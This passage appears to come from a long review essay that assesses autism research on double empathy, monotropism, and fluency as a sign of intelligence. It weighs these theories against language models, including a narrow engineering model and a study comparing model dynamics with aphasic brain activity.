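The follow-up confirmed that autistic people can pass information to each other about as well as non-autistic people can, which is hard to reconcile with a general deficit in communication. It did not confirm the claim specific to the double empathy problem, that communication breaks down in mixed pairs. The researchers suggest that their more varied sample may have hidden the effect, or that the younger autistic participants masked more, which made communication in the mixed chains smoother. All the participants communicated in speech, and their average IQs were fairly high.

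The task is also a weak test of Milton's theory. Retelling a story takes memory and clear speech, but it doesn't require people to work out what their partner wants or why they said something, which is where Milton says misunderstanding arises. The 2025 result is therefore weaker evidence against his theory, and the 2020 result was never strong evidence for it.

Two other studies tested something closer to ordinary mutual understanding, and neither found an advantage for similar people. *Communication Efficiency in Autism is Unaffected by Neurotype Match* found that pairing people of the same neurotype did not affect how efficiently they communicated in a referencing task, in which partners have to establish what they are both talking about. In *Inferring Thoughts by and of Individuals With and Without Autism* (2026), 106 adults, 55 of them autistic, watched conversations between an autistic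 and a non-autistic person and inferred what each was thinking. The researchers had predicted an advantage for the autistic viewers but did not find one.

### Reading a storyteller's feelings

Rum, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People*, tested how well autistic and non-autistic people understand each other's emotions. The researchers included Simon Baron-Cohen, who developed the mindblindness account. They filmed five autistic and five non-autistic adults telling emotional personal stories. Then 141 autistic and 94 non-autistic people each watched two films, one with an autistic storyteller and one with a non-autistic storyteller, and continuously rated how good or bad the storyteller felt. They also rated 12 emotions, such as anger and pride.

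The researchers measured accuracy by comparing these ratings with the storytellers' own. This avoids a weakness of the Eyes Test, whose answer key is based on agreement among judges. If most judges misread an autistic face in the same way, their misreading would become the correct answer on such a test.

Autistic and non-autistic raters were about equally accurate overall. Autistic raters may have done relatively better with autistic storytellers, but the effect was small (*d* = 0.13) and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). The supplement to *Nuances of Double Empathy* gives the average accuracy for each storyteller. A score of zero means no agreement with the storyteller, and a negative score means the ratings tended to move in the opposite direction.

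| Storyteller | Autistic raters | Non-autistic raters |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic, A | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Autistic, B | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Autistic, C | 0.05 | −0.22 |
| Autistic, D | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Autistic, E | −0.43 | −0.55 |
| Average of the five autistic storytellers | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Average of the five non-autistic storytellers | 0.42 | 0.42 |

About two thirds of the autistic raters' advantage with autistic storytellers comes from storyteller C. Without C, the two groups of raters would differ by only about 0.03, so the result depends too much on one person's film to support a theory of autistic communication.

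Once the researchers' model accounted for group membership, about three quarters of the remaining variation in accuracy came from differences between storytellers, and less than 2% came from stable differences between raters. Both groups read storyteller A very well and storyteller E backwards. On average, people found the autistic storytellers harder to read, as in Cheang and colleagues' study, but with five storytellers of each kind, that gap could easily be due to chance. A larger study would need many more storytellers rather than more raters.

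Non-autistic raters said they felt more empathy for the storytellers (*d* = 0.67) and were more interested in hearing another story, but were no more accurate. In *When We Misread Autistic People*, a summary from the researchers' university, Steigman (2026) adds that autistic participants often described thinking carefully about their answers. Self-rated empathy was a poor guide to accuracy here, which is a reason to distrust studies that measure empathy only by questionnaire.

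All the raters came from the Cambridge Autism Research Database. Non-autistic people who volunteer for autism research may know autistic people unusually well, which could improve their understanding, according to Milton's argument. The autistic volunteers may not represent autistic people who need more support.

### Whether the theory is too loose to test

Livingston and colleagues (2024) argue in *The double empathy problem* that the theory is part of the difficulty. They say that work on double empathy defines its concepts poorly and that researchers confuse it with many other ideas. Without clear definitions, researchers can't choose measures that fit the concepts or derive a prediction that could turn out false. Milton uses "empathy" for understanding another person's mental states and motives, whereas many psychologists use it for sharing someone's feelings. The chain experiments measured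 remembered details and rapport rather than either kind of empathy.

The same critics make further objections in The Conversation's *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?*. They say that some of the studies cited in support of the theory weren't designed to test it, and that many rely on participants' own reports instead of expert evaluation. They also say that contact with different kinds of people can increase empathy, which the theory does not predict. That point is a little unfair to Milton, who explicitly makes an exception for non-autistic people close to an autistic person. But people who don't oppose the theory also find it vague. *Interpersonal Adjustment as An Account for Communication Challenges*, which proposes a way to measure the mismatch, agrees that the theory "has lacked a formal operationalization".

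Expert evaluation would have its own problems. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023) had 102 non-autistic students rate recorded conversations, and the students tended to rate non-autistic people and their conversations most favourably. Outsiders may look for the wrong signs. *Communication in Autistic Adults*, a review, reports that more eye contact and small signals of listening go with higher rapport in non-autistic pairs but lower rapport in autistic pairs. A clinician who treated more eye contact as a sign of rapport in both would therefore misjudge the autistic pairs.

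*In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) accuses the critics of a double standard. Research on the supposed empathy deficit is no clearer about its central concept than double empathy research, since a review by Bollen found 31 different conceptions of empathy in autism research. Common empathy questionnaires also ask about behaviour in which autistic people differ, so they may measure autism rather than empathy. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects double empathy while keeping the deficit account, but it does not make double empathy easier to test.

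Bollen and van Grunsven also argue that trouble between two autistic people need not contradict the theory, because autistic people grow up learning non-autistic norms and may still mask with each other. This is plausible, but if good understanding between autistic people supports the theory and poor understanding is put down to masking, no result could count against it. The deficit account had the same problem with compensation. Researchers would need to measure masking separately, and Crompton and colleagues suggest future studies use a questionnaire for this.

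Bollen and van Grunsven argue that if the evidence for the two accounts is equally shaky, ethics should decide between them, because the deficit account has encouraged people to treat autistic people as less than human. That is a good reason for a clinician to consider whether she has misunderstood her patient before she blames the patient's autism, but it doesn't show how often either of them misunderstands the other. Livingston and her colleagues worry that people already cite the theory to claim that health professionals generally cannot understand autistic patients. But Bollen and van Grunsven note that the critics agree there is support for the theory's claim that non-autistic people have difficulty empathizing with autistic people.

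### Whether a chatbot can be the other party

A later definition of the double empathy problem, quoted in *The social self*, describes a breakdown in understanding "that can happen between any two people". A similar breakdown can happen between a person and a chatbot. GPT-4, for example, scored low on the faux pas test because it answered cautiously and the question gave no credit for caution. A tester who knew only how people usually answer would have concluded that the model lacked the ability being tested.

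Testers can therefore apply Milton's suspicion of one-sided explanations without deciding whether a model has a mind. They should try several ways of asking before they conclude that a model can't do something. But they shouldn't assume that every misunderstanding between a person and a model comes from their differences. In Rocca and colleagues' game, even two copies of the same model often failed to choose the same word.

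The rest of Milton's argument is much harder to extend to chatbots. He calls the problem "double" because both people experience it, though it hurts one more than the other. Nobody has shown that a chatbot experiences anything when a conversation fails. This also limits what researchers can measure. Rum and colleagues could check a rater's guess against what the storyteller reported feeling. A chatbot can produce such a report too, but Kim and colleagues changed how models rated their own feelings by suppressing a single internal signal, so the report would be a very poor standard for checking guesses. Researchers can test whether people predict what a model will *do*, which is only part of what Milton means by understanding.

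Milton's argument is also about unequal power. Autistic people learn the majority's habits under pressure, while the majority can mostly ignore theirs. The parallel with language models is superficial. A model's training covers far more about people than most users know about language models, but the model faced no such pressure. Developers trained it on text written mostly by the majority and adjusted it to produce responses people like, and they can adjust it again if it still misinterprets people. Milton objects to treating autistic people this way, with others modifying them until they fit in. The same objection isn't needed when developers correct a customer-service chatbot that misinterprets a refund request.

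Models are also not neutral between autistic and non-autistic people. An autistic user may encounter the majority's assumptions again in a chatbot's answers, and some models produce answers that blame the autistic speaker when a conversation goes wrong. In that case, Milton's argument applies quite directly to the people whose text and preferences shaped the model, rather than to the model itself.

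*NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to teach non-autistic people about misunderstandings of this kind. Users chat with a character who is direct and literal, a style the researchers describe as common among autistic people. The program rewrites each message in three ways, and the user chooses one to send. If the user picks an ambiguous version, such as "Can you open the window?" meant as a request, the character may ask what it means. The program then explains the misunderstanding and suggests a clearer message. Autistic advisers checked the scenarios.

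All 12 non-autistic participants afterwards described autism as a social difference that "needs understanding by others". This is encouraging, but it does not show that they would understand a real autistic person any better. Most of them also thought the character portrayed autism accurately, which Haroon and colleagues take as a warning that people may readily accept a model's misrepresentations of disability. Someone who learns to get on with the character has become used to only a few traits that developers described in a prompt, and two autistic people can be as different as storytellers A and E.

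### Practice with unfamiliar minds

The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that autistic people may be better than others at dealing with chatbots. In *LLMs and neurodiversity*, a 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he predicted that language models would give autistic people a large boost on average, because autistic people are used to communicating with beings whose minds work very differently from their own. He added that many are good with text and with large amounts of information. He also predicted that language models would benefit people with ADHD, who could control the pace and direction of their learning. Cowen called both hypotheses untested and offered little support beyond a friend's report of an autistic relative who found GPT a revelation.

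Milton's remark that autistic people often know the majority better than the majority knows them makes it somewhat plausible that they have an advantage with chatbots. But that knowledge is about non-autistic people, so it might help with a chatbot because the chatbot writes like them. In that case, the advantage should be greatest with the chatbots that sound most like non-autistic people. If autistic people instead have a general skill with strange minds, it should be greatest with the oddest systems.

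The evidence that practice creates such a skill is thin. In Rum and colleagues' study, autistic raters read non-autistic storytellers only as well as non-autistic raters did, despite decades of living among non-autistic people. Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues' games give Cowen more support, since autistic adults did better than non-autistic adults against one of the four programs. But that program only learned players' habits and is very different from a language model.

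Some evidence also suggests that autistic people like using language models. Haroon and colleagues cite a study by Jang and colleagues in which autistic people preferred a language model to their coworkers for help with communication at work. They gave convenience, neutrality and privacy as reasons. Those would appeal to many non-autistic employees too, and someone can prefer a model's advice without being any better at understanding the model. For example, an autistic employee may prefer it because she is tired of coworkers judging her for asking.

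A proper test of Cowen's idea would ask autistic and non-autistic people to predict where the same unfamiliar model will go wrong, then measure how quickly each group improves. The researchers would have to match the groups for experience with chatbots and skill in written language, since either could produce an advantage unrelated to understanding unfamiliar minds. They could then repeat the test with a model that writes much more strangely, to see whether any advantage grows or disappears.

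## Monotropism as a design principle for language models

Monotropism, like the double empathy problem, is a theory that autistic people helped to develop, but it concerns attention within one person rather than what happens between people. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho et al., 2026) proposes using it as a template for language models that know one subject thoroughly and almost nothing else. People who call a chatbot autistic usually mean that it lacks something, but this paper treats the likeness as an advantage.

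### Attention as a limited resource

*Attention, monotropism and the diagnostic criteria for autism* (Murray, Lesser and Lawson, 2005) is the main statement of the theory. It assumes that attention is limited, so a person's interests compete for it. Some people spread their attention over many mildly active interests (polytropism), while others concentrate it on a few that they feel strongly about (monotropism). Murray and colleagues suppose that this tendency varies continuously across the population and is largely genetic, and that clinicians diagnose autism in people near the monotropic end.

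They then try to derive the diagnostic criteria from it. Conversation is hard because a listener has to follow words, faces and gestures while preparing a reply. One autistic person quoted in the article looks away from speakers because watching their faces interferes with listening. An unexpected change is frightening because it breaks the person's focus when no other interest is ready to replace it. Rocking or hand-flapping provides something familiar to focus on. Interrupted attention might even explain a loss of early speech. If an adult keeps saying "cat" while a toddler is looking at a ball, the words interrupt her, and she may lose interest in them.

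The theory also offers a different explanation for trouble with other people's beliefs. An autistic person may solve a false-belief task that she fully understands, yet miss what a friend believes in a noisy room where too much is happening. Murray and colleagues therefore describe difficulties rather than inabilities, since the attention a person has available changes with time and motivation.

### Evidence from questionnaires and laboratories

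Murray and colleagues wrote that they were interpreting known facts about autism, not establishing new ones. Researchers have only recently begun to test the theory. The usual measure is the Monotropism Questionnaire, 47 statements that a group of autistic adults wrote from their own experience and academic knowledge. More than 1,100 people completed it for the original study, about 700 of them autistic, according to the website Monotropism. Autistic people and people with ADHD tend to score significantly higher than average, but Fergus Murray, in *Monotropism Questionnaire Online*, writes that it is "too early to say" whether all autistic people are monotropic. The difference in scores is also weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because the statements draw on autistic people's own experiences, and autistic respondents would probably agree with them more often even if scarce attention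 did not explain those experiences.

*Monotropism, Hyperfocus, or Autotelic Personality?*, a survey of 111 autistic and 39 non-autistic adults, found that the autistic group reported more monotropism and more intense focus, but also more inattention. These can occur together because, as *Hyperfocus or flow?* points out, a child can be completely absorbed in one activity and badly distracted in another, depending on how much each interests her. But the survey also found many separate dimensions of attention, none of which explained much of the variation, so a single scale from monotropic to polytropic may be too simple.

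Laboratory results are less favourable to monotropism. In *Investigating Autistic Hyper-Focus and Monotropism*, 18 autistic adolescents and their caregivers reported more intense focus than a comparison group of 22, but the brain responses used as signs of such focus did not differ between the groups. The measures of attention were mostly unrelated to each other. The sample was small, and following instructions in a laboratory may not resemble being absorbed in something one loves.

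Parsons, Bayliss and Remington (2017), in *A few of my favorite things*, built a task around each participant's passion. A car enthusiast, for example, had to find a word among meaningless strings of letters and classify it as a make of car or motorbike, while ignoring a picture beside the list. When the word appeared alone, a picture from the wrong category slowed both the 14 autistic and the 15 non-autistic participants by just over 40 milliseconds. When five strings surrounded the word, the wrong picture still slowed the non-autistic group by about 60 milliseconds but did not slow the autistic group.

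This is the opposite of what we would expect if strong interests automatically captured autistic people's attention. Monotropism could still explain the result if the autistic participants were concentrating so hard on the word that they had no attention left for the picture. But then they should also have been better at ignoring other pictures, and in a second experiment with musical instruments the two groups did not differ significantly.

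That reply shows how easily the theory can accommodate a result after the fact. Lawson (2025), in *Research by autistic researchers*, believes that monotropism explains all aspects of autistic experience, including both heightened and dulled senses. On this account, a noise is overwhelming if attention is on it, and a broken elbow goes unnoticed if attention is elsewhere. Both explanations are plausible, but to test them, researchers need to establish where someone's attention is before they measure the reaction. Lawson, who describes the 2005 article's three authors as autistic, calls the theory descriptive for now, which seems right. It has helped many autistic people make sense of their lives, and there is some evidence for the pattern it describes, but much less for the proposed cause.

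### Training a model on one subject

Leitão Filho and colleagues turn the theory into a definition. Attention is monotropic if

Σ f(d) ≈ A, summed over the few subjects d in D*

where A is all the attention available, f(d) is the attention that goes to subject d, and D* is a small selection from all possible subjects. In a language model, they replace attention with capacity, meaning how much the network can learn to represent.

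Their monotropic language model must have four properties. Its developers deliberately restrict the training data to one domain. They aim for the best possible performance there and accept poor performance elsewhere. The data come from tested physical, mathematical or logical models instead of the open web. Finally, the language model behaves predictably within its domain and is obviously incompetent outside it.

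The team's example, Mini-Enedina, analyses the shafts that transmit power in machines. It uses Timoshenko beam theory, which accounts for both bending and shear, the sliding of a beam's layers past each other. A program generated 60,000 problems in Portuguese, solved them numerically and discarded any that failed its checks. The easiest problems involve working out how far a shaft bends, harder ones the stress inside it, and the hardest whether repeated loading will eventually break it. The team trained Mini-Enedina only on this set. It has 37.5 million adjustable settings, while general models typically have billions.

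The researchers tested it on 6,000 new problems from the same source, mainly by measuring perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and N is the number of tokens. A perfect predictor scores 1. Mini-Enedina scored 1.08 to 1.09, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 93%.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the answers consist largely of computer code and formatting that hardly change from one problem to the next. Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity is probably higher on the numbers and the reasoning. If all the uncertainty were in one token out of twenty, perplexity on those tokens would be about 4.7. Every answer had the required structure. The paper reports 100% for "numerical grounding" but does not explain how the team calculated it, so it is unclear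 how often the final result was right. On the hardest problems, 15% of answers did not end where they should have.

No engineer checked the answers. The team also didn't take a general model and train it further on the same problems, so the results cannot show that training on nothing else helped. The paper's evidence that general models are bad at such calculations includes a 2023 study of ChatGPT, which is a poor guide to the models of 2026. Mini-Enedina does show that a very small network can learn to produce long, correctly structured solutions to one kind of problem.

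### Why a broken answer can be safer

When the researchers asked Mini-Enedina about history, literature or general physics, it repeated tokens and produced nothing coherent. They count this as an advantage, though they would have preferred an explicit refusal. If someone without engineering training asks a general chatbot how much load a shaft can carry, they can't tell a wrong figure from a right one in a fluent paragraph, and people tend to trust automated systems that sound confident. If the chatbot produced a page of repeated fragments instead, the same person would know to ask an engineer.

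They express the argument as expected harm:

E[H] = Σ P(d) × ε(d) × H(d)

P(d) is the chance that a question belongs to domain d, ε(d) is the model's error rate there, and H(d) is the harm that an error causes. When everyone can see that the model has failed, H(d) is almost zero, because nobody acts on the answer. But the formula leaves out what people lose when they get no help, so a model that never answered anything would count as the safest.

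In practice, dangerous questions may come from just outside the model's domain. Mini-Enedina is meant for cylindrical shafts and cannot analyse plates or materials that behave nonlinearly. The researchers report its failures on distant subjects, but not how it responds to a question about a plate that is worded like one about a shaft. It might produce a well-formatted solution to the wrong problem, the kind of error they want to avoid. They acknowledge that domains have unclear boundaries and that recognising questions outside them is still an unsolved engineering problem.

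### Whether the model resembles monotropic attention

Murray and colleagues describe what someone attends to at a particular moment. An autistic woman absorbed in birdwatching still knows how to order lunch, even if she finds it hard to do while listening to a warbler, and next year she may be absorbed in something else. Mini-Enedina's domain stays the same unless somebody retrains the model. When it fails on a history question, it does so because it never learned any history, not because beams are occupying its attention. The formal definition also omits interest, which is central to the theory. Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that human monotropism involves emotion, motivation and a body, and call their comparison a functional analogy.

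The analogy adds little to the ordinary term "specialised model". Two of the four properties, a restricted domain and a preference for depth, are what specialisation means. The other two don't come from the theory of autism. Murray and colleagues never suggest that autistic people learn only from verified sources, and they expect the strong beliefs formed within an interest to be idiosyncratic and resistant to correction. They also don't say that autistic people become incoherent when the subject changes. Engineers built the paper's examples of successful specialisation, such as the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2, without using monotropism.

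The theory does contribute a standard, which is to judge a mind or a machine by how well it suits its task instead of how closely it matches a generalist. That is a good correction for anyone who thinks a model must do everything. But the paper does not yet derive a testable prediction about models from monotropism, so what Hesse called the neutral analogy remains unexplored.

The name could also give readers a false idea of what autistic people know. *Autistic interests* (Caldwell-Harris, 2026) analysed 260 posts from online discussions, most of them in forums for autistic women. The interests were often very specific, but a fifth of the posts described a wide range of intellectual interests. The same person might read about marine biology and Victorian architecture. Nearly a third of the posts mentioned how current interests differed from earlier ones. People who answer such questions online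 may have more interests than most, and the study focused on adults without intellectual disability. Still, the findings fit the theory, in which a person has few strong interests at a time. Over a lifetime, those interests can add up to a great deal of knowledge. A model that its makers call "deliberately incompetent" outside one branch of engineering does not represent that breadth of knowledge well, and the label could reinforce an old stereotype.

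### The response from Stimpunks

Stimpunks, a neurodivergent-led group, welcomes engineers' use of monotropism, a theory of autistic attention, as a source of ideas after decades in which developers built technology to correct autistic people. The group also argues that general chatbots repeat the view of autism as a defect because most online text about disabled people is written by people who aren't disabled, and that the chatbots' fluent, confident tone makes this error hard for readers to notice.

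Stimpunks runs its own question-answering tool, which uses a general model to search a collection of writing by neurodivergent and disabled people. Its failures are less visible than Mini-Enedina's because, when the collection doesn't cover a question, the underlying model can still produce a fluent answer from its original training. Stimpunks therefore links every answer to a page that a person wrote, so that readers can check the source. It describes this as limiting the tool's authority, whereas Leitão Filho and colleagues limit the model's competence. The safeguard is sensible but depends on readers following the link.

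Stimpunks mainly criticizes the paper for offering "an engineering analogy, not a politics". It compares AI systems that claim abilities they lack with school or workplace accommodations that exist in policy but fail in practice. In both cases, the people relying on them find out too late. The criticism is fair in that the paper uses the language of neurodiversity without discussing what autistic people might need, though a paper on beam analysis can hardly be expected to reform schools. Stimpunks overstates its case when it says the paper "proved a point" autistic communities had been making for twenty years, because the success of a narrow program would not be evidence about how autistic people think or how others should treat them.

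### Computers that suit monotropic people

Stimpunks also points out that the connection between monotropism and computers is much older. Murray and Lesser (1999) called the computer "naturally monotropic", meaning it suits people whose attention is narrow. A program has clear boundaries and definite rules, and its user can make mistakes safely. Other people can see on the screen what the user is focusing on, so they can join in without pulling the user's attention away.

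Their main example is Ferenc Virag, an autistic teenager who had hardly spoken since he was about 13. At 14, he learned to use an animation program on Murray's home computer. His first film had 16 frames, and his next had more than 1,000, in which he explored how to make shapes turn, divide and rejoin. He later made a 144-frame film in which a white line travels around the screen and reconnects with itself, and he grinned when he saw it reconnect. A boy in another family had previously led his mother to things only when he wanted help, but he fetched her to show that he could draw rainbows.

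Murray and Lesser chose these few cases and were partly involved in them, so the cases cannot show how many autistic people benefit from computers. They are good evidence against the claim that people like Ferenc cannot plan or concentrate. They also support a different kind of comparison, based on how well a computer suits an autistic person, which does not require the two to be alike.

A chatbot lacks several features that Murray and Lesser valued. It communicates mostly in words, can answer the same question differently each time, and gives its user no clear boundary to work within. A narrow model might restore some predictability, but failing as Mini-Enedina does, with a screen of broken text, would be a poor choice. Murray and colleagues describe how frightening it can be when something familiar suddenly stops making sense, and broken text could have that effect. A short, consistent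 message that the program can't answer would be less distressing and just as hard to mistake for an answer.

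## Fluent language as a sign of thought in people and in chatbots

People tend to take fluent speech as a sign of intelligence and halting or absent speech as a sign that intelligence is missing. In *Language Is a Poor Heuristic for Intelligence* (2023), the writer Karawynn Long argues that this habit leads people to underrate nonspeaking autistic people and deaf people, and to overrate chatbots. Long, who is autistic, also claims that language models comprehend nothing at all, but the case for that claim is much weaker than the case against judging intelligence by fluency.

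### Underrating people and overrating chatbots

Long read many accounts by autistic people who had lived for a decade or more without a way to communicate. Adults assumed they had an intellectual disability and talked about them in their presence. Some could already read well but had to repeat alphabet drills for years. Long also describes how hearing people have treated deaf people. Aristotle thought people born deaf could not reason, and the English word "dumb" came to mean both "speechless" and "stupid".

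Most of these examples concern speech rather than language. A deaf person who signs has a full language, and someone with apraxia, which makes it hard to plan the mouth movements for speech, may understand every word. The observer's mistake in these cases is to treat speech as the only evidence of what a person knows.

Long goes further and suggests that many nonspeaking autistic children, perhaps most, have ordinary intelligence. The accounts can't show this because, as Long acknowledges, they come only from people who eventually found a way to communicate. But they do show that the usual inference can be badly wrong, with terrible results for the person.

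As evidence of the opposite mistake, inferring thought from fluent language, Long points out that image generators appeared at about the same time as chatbots but led to far less speculation about whether they had minds. Long concludes that people respond specifically to fluent language. That is plausible, but chatbots also answer questions, apologise and call themselves "I", whereas an image generator just returns a picture. It would be fairer to compare a chatbot with a program that writes equally fluent encyclopedia entries but doesn't converse.

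### Who writes letterboard messages

Some of the people Long read about spell out sentences on a letterboard, often with an assistant beside them. Researchers and clinicians disagree about who composes these messages. The dispute began with facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the typist's hand or arm. In the 1990s, researchers showed the helper and the typist different pictures and asked the typist to name what they saw. The typed answers usually matched the helper's picture, and many helpers had believed they were not influencing the answers.

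In the newer letterboard methods, the assistant usually holds the board and gives prompts without touching the speller. In 2018, the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association advised against one of these, the Rapid Prompting Method, partly because nobody had shown that the words were the disabled person's own. Supporters cite a 2020 study by Vikram Jaswal and colleagues, who tracked the eyes of nine nonspeaking autistic letterboard users. The participants usually looked at each letter before pointing to it, and they pointed quickly and accurately. Jaswal and colleagues argued that someone following an assistant's cues could hardly have done this.

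Critics reply that an assistant who holds the board can still give cues, and that the study did not test spellers by asking about something the assistant didn't know. Some supporters object that such tests put spellers under hostile scrutiny, which could make them fail. Jaswal's group later found that many nonspeaking autistic people tapped letters on a screen faster when the letters spelled a sentence. This suggests that they knew how to spell, but it doesn't show who composes the messages on a letterboard.

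Until letterboard users pass such tests, their messages are weak evidence for Long's argument. But Long also mentions people who type on ordinary keyboards or use speech software on a tablet, and there is no reason to doubt that those who do so without help write their own messages. Anyone who concludes from doubts about a method that the person using it has nothing to say is making the mistake that Long describes.

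### The claim that models comprehend nothing

Long's claim about models relies on the linguist Emily Bender's argument that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Long concludes that no language model can develop "the faintest comprehension" of its words, and that these models have no mental model of reality to update. On this view, a chatbot that corrects itself is only producing another answer by chance.

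Research since 2023 has made that absolute claim hard to defend. As described earlier, Prakash and colleagues found that a model links each character in a story to what that character knows, and Steele and colleagues found separate internal routes to what is true and what somebody believes. These internal representations cover only small, imaginary situations, but they are more than statistics about which words occur together. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. A system can't solve new problems like these just by repeating answers to old ones.

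The same article expresses doubt that models understand language as people do, and the models' uneven results are a reason to take that doubt seriously. The cognitive scientist Tenenbaum (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 did as well as the top 0.1% of American high school students on a difficult mathematics contest but could not play tic-tac-toe. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the same contest but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. Newer models have since replaced both, but few people would have such a mix of strengths and weaknesses.

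Whether Long is right therefore depends on what "comprehension" means. If it means representing a situation and using that representation to answer new questions, models have some comprehension. If it requires feelings and a body, as other passages of the essay suggest, these results are not evidence for or against it. Long's warning applies under both definitions, because the evidence for comprehension comes from hard problems and internal measurements rather than from how well the text reads.

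### Reasoning after language loss

Neuroscientists have studied the relation between language and thought in people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a patient who had lost most grammar but could still pass theory-of-mind tests. Many people with severe aphasia understand some single words and gestures, so researchers can explain the false-belief stories used in these tests with few or no full sentences.

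*Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning* describes a later case that ruled out another explanation. Some psychologists had linked children's understanding of belief to sentences that contain another sentence, such as "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket". The patient, PH, had lost the ability to use that grammar too, yet did almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief tasks.

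Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, extended this work to logic. They tested two people whose understanding of spoken and written sentences was no better than guessing. In one task, a participant might see that the list 5, 7 became 7, 5, 7 and have to work out the rule. In another, they completed a pattern of shapes. Both participants did well, scoring 25 and 26 out of 30 on the patterns. Kean and colleagues also scanned healthy adults and found that the brain's language areas responded little or not at all to logical reasoning.

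*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) combines such cases with years of brain scans. The language areas respond to speech, writing and signing, but not to mathematics or computer code. Reasoning about other people mainly involves a different network. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that none of the forms of thought researchers have tested in adults requires language.

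One well-documented case of an adult who can reason about beliefs without working grammar is enough to show that such reasoning doesn't require it. To show that language is not *sufficient* for thought, researchers need the reverse case, in which someone has the language but not the reasoning. Siegal (2001), in *Mind over grammar*, finds it in studies of deaf children, whose knowledge of grammar does not by itself explain how well they reason about minds. Finding both patterns, called a double dissociation, also rules out that one task is simply harder than the other.

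But these adults had decades of ordinary conversation before their injuries. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in adults do not show that language and thought develop separately. Kean and colleagues accept that their results don't settle how children learn to reason. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, rejects the larger conclusion and argues that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. The evidence from these patients makes it hard to claim that language creates all complex thought, though it may still create some kinds that nobody has tested.

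The patients also differ from nonspeaking autistic children because the patients learned to talk and then lost language to a stroke. The aphasia research therefore supports Long's general point that a lack of language does not imply a lack of thought, but it can't show what a particular child understands. To learn that, someone has to find a way for the child to answer.

### Formal and functional competence

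The same research has shaped how some scientists describe language models. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) distinguishes formal competence (knowledge of a language's rules and patterns) from functional competence (the ability to understand and use language in the world). A grammatical sentence that recommends storing ice cream in the oven shows only formal competence. The paper found that the models it discussed, which are now very old, had surprisingly good formal competence but unreliable functional competence.

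This distinction explains why good grammar is poor evidence of good reasoning, but it does not show that a fluent model can't reason. Language and reasoning are largely separate in the brain, but they may not be in a network trained to predict text. Researchers are now looking for this separation inside models. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) suggests that if models lack it, developers may need new designs or training methods to produce it.

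### Comparing models with aphasic brains

People with Wernicke's aphasia speak with normal rhythm and grammar but often make little sense. Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia*, saw a resemblance between this speech and chatbots' fluent errors, and looked for a similarity between brain activity and the models' internal activity. They used brain scans, taken at rest, of 234 people with aphasia after a stroke, 15 who had had a stroke but no aphasia, and 63 who had had neither.

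The researchers divided each person's cortex into nine networks and recorded whether each was active or inactive at each moment, which gives 512 possible patterns (2⁹). They then fitted an equation that gives every pattern V an "energy":

E(V) = −Σ hᵢσᵢ − ½ΣΣ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

Here σᵢ is +1 if network i is active and −1 if it is not. The number hᵢ reflects how readily network i is active, and Jᵢⱼ reflects how strongly networks i and j tend to be active together. Common patterns have low energy, and a pattern with energy one unit lower than another's is about 2.7 times as common.

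The result resembles a landscape with valleys at the common patterns. The researchers simulated a ball moving through it for 100,000 steps, usually downhill but sometimes up. They measured how long it stayed in each valley and how often it moved between each pair of valleys. They summarised both measures with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all the valleys get equal shares and close to 1 if a few get almost everything.

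In the group the researchers call receptive aphasia, the ball's movements were concentrated on a few routes. In the group they call expressive aphasia, its time was spread unusually evenly among the valleys. Within the receptive group, people with more concentrated movement tended to have poorer comprehension (r = −0.53).

Watanabe and colleagues then applied the method to four language models, using nine clusters of artificial neurons in place of the nine brain networks. Both coefficients were significantly higher in the models than in people with expressive aphasia or no aphasia. The difference between the models and people with receptive aphasia was less clear. In the University of Tokyo's *A similarity between language models and aphasia points to diagnoses for both* (2025), Watanabe says, "We're not saying chatbots have brain damage," but adds that they may be locked into a rigid pattern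 that limits how they use stored knowledge.

There are several reasons to doubt that interpretation:

- **The groups.** Only six people had Wernicke's aphasia, so a failure to find a difference between them and a model means little. The other 46 in the receptive group had conduction aphasia, in which clinicians usually find that comprehension is fairly good and repeating words is the main difficulty.
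- **The models.** One of the four, Google's ALBERT, does not write text in normal use, so it can't produce fluent nonsense. The researchers passed its activity through the same layer 200,000 times, whereas normal use takes a couple of dozen passes. The other three continued from 20 tokens of text to a fixed length, even past the point where they would normally have stopped.
- **The time window.** The researchers write that they discarded the first 10,000 steps of each run. GPT-2's run had only 1,023 steps, so they must have treated it differently, but they do not explain how.
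- **The order of events.** The equation uses only how often networks are active, separately and in pairs. If someone shuffled the recorded patterns into a random order, the landscape would be the same. The ball's movements are therefore a simulation based on which patterns are common, not a record of how signals moved through a brain or a model.

Most importantly, the researchers did not check whether models with higher coefficients make more mistakes. The measure has some meaning in people because it is linked to comprehension, but no comparable link supports its use in models. Scientists have used the same method on gut microbes in rodents, so it can find valleys in systems unrelated to language. A good control would be an untrained network, or a series of models that differ in accuracy.

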